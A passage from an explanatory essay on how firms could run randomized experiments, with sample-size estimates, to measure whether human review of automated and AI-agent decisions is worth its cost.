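A firm could avoid most of these problems by randomly choosing which decisions people review. The system would decide every case. Half of its decisions would take effect immediately, and the other half would wait for a reviewer who could change them. Both halves would contain the same mix of easy and hard cases and come from the same model, so layoffs and software updates could not explain a difference between them. A third group, in which people reviewed only flagged cases, would test exception-based review.

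To measure its returns, a firm would have to log the system's choice, any override, the reviewer's time and the delay for each decision. It would also have to record later losses, which might take days to appear for a refund and years for a loan. Lenders face a selective-labels problem because they observe repayment only from applicants they approve. To avoid it, they would need to approve a small random share of the applicants they would otherwise refuse.

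Measuring the effect of even ordinary errors takes a lot of data. In the worked example, where review loses $0.28 per decision, a firm would need about 235,000 decisions for an 80% chance of distinguishing that loss from breaking even. At 10,000 decisions a month, collecting that many would take about two years.

A firm could get an answer sooner by having people review every decision and then applying a random half of their overrides, much as the car-parts chain did. Reviewers in the example change only 414 of every 10,000 decisions, so the comparison can focus on those. It would need about 73,000 decisions, or seven months. However, reviewers may become careless if they know the firm will ignore half their changes, so it shouldn't tell them which ones.

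Measuring whether review prevents rare disasters requires data from many firms. If one in 50,000 unreviewed decisions causes a disaster and reviewers prevent 60% of these disasters, detecting the difference with the same reliability would take about three million decisions. One firm would need 25 years to make that many, but 50 firms of the same size would need only six months. The firms would have to agree in advance on what counts as an error and a loss, and publish the combined results whether or not review was worth its cost. They should also use a variety of AI models, because 50 firms running the same model could all have the same fault.

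Comparing individual decisions would still miss some benefits. A reviewer with fewer cases might do other work better, and that improvement would not appear in the results for either group of decisions. To capture it, some firms could also drop review for randomly chosen teams and compare their total results with those of teams that keep it. Where the law requires human involvement, researchers could compare different kinds of review but could not remove review entirely.

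AI agents complicate the design because a person may step in halfway through a long task. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *From Tasks to Turns*, saved the state of such tasks before and after a person's instruction, then let the agent finish alone from each point. In 409 of 506 comparisons from real users' sessions, the final quality was the same. The instructions may still have saved the agent work in those cases. The second saved state also includes what the agent did after receiving the instruction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the instruction's effect. A firm could isolate it by restarting the agent twice from the first point, once with the instruction and once without it.
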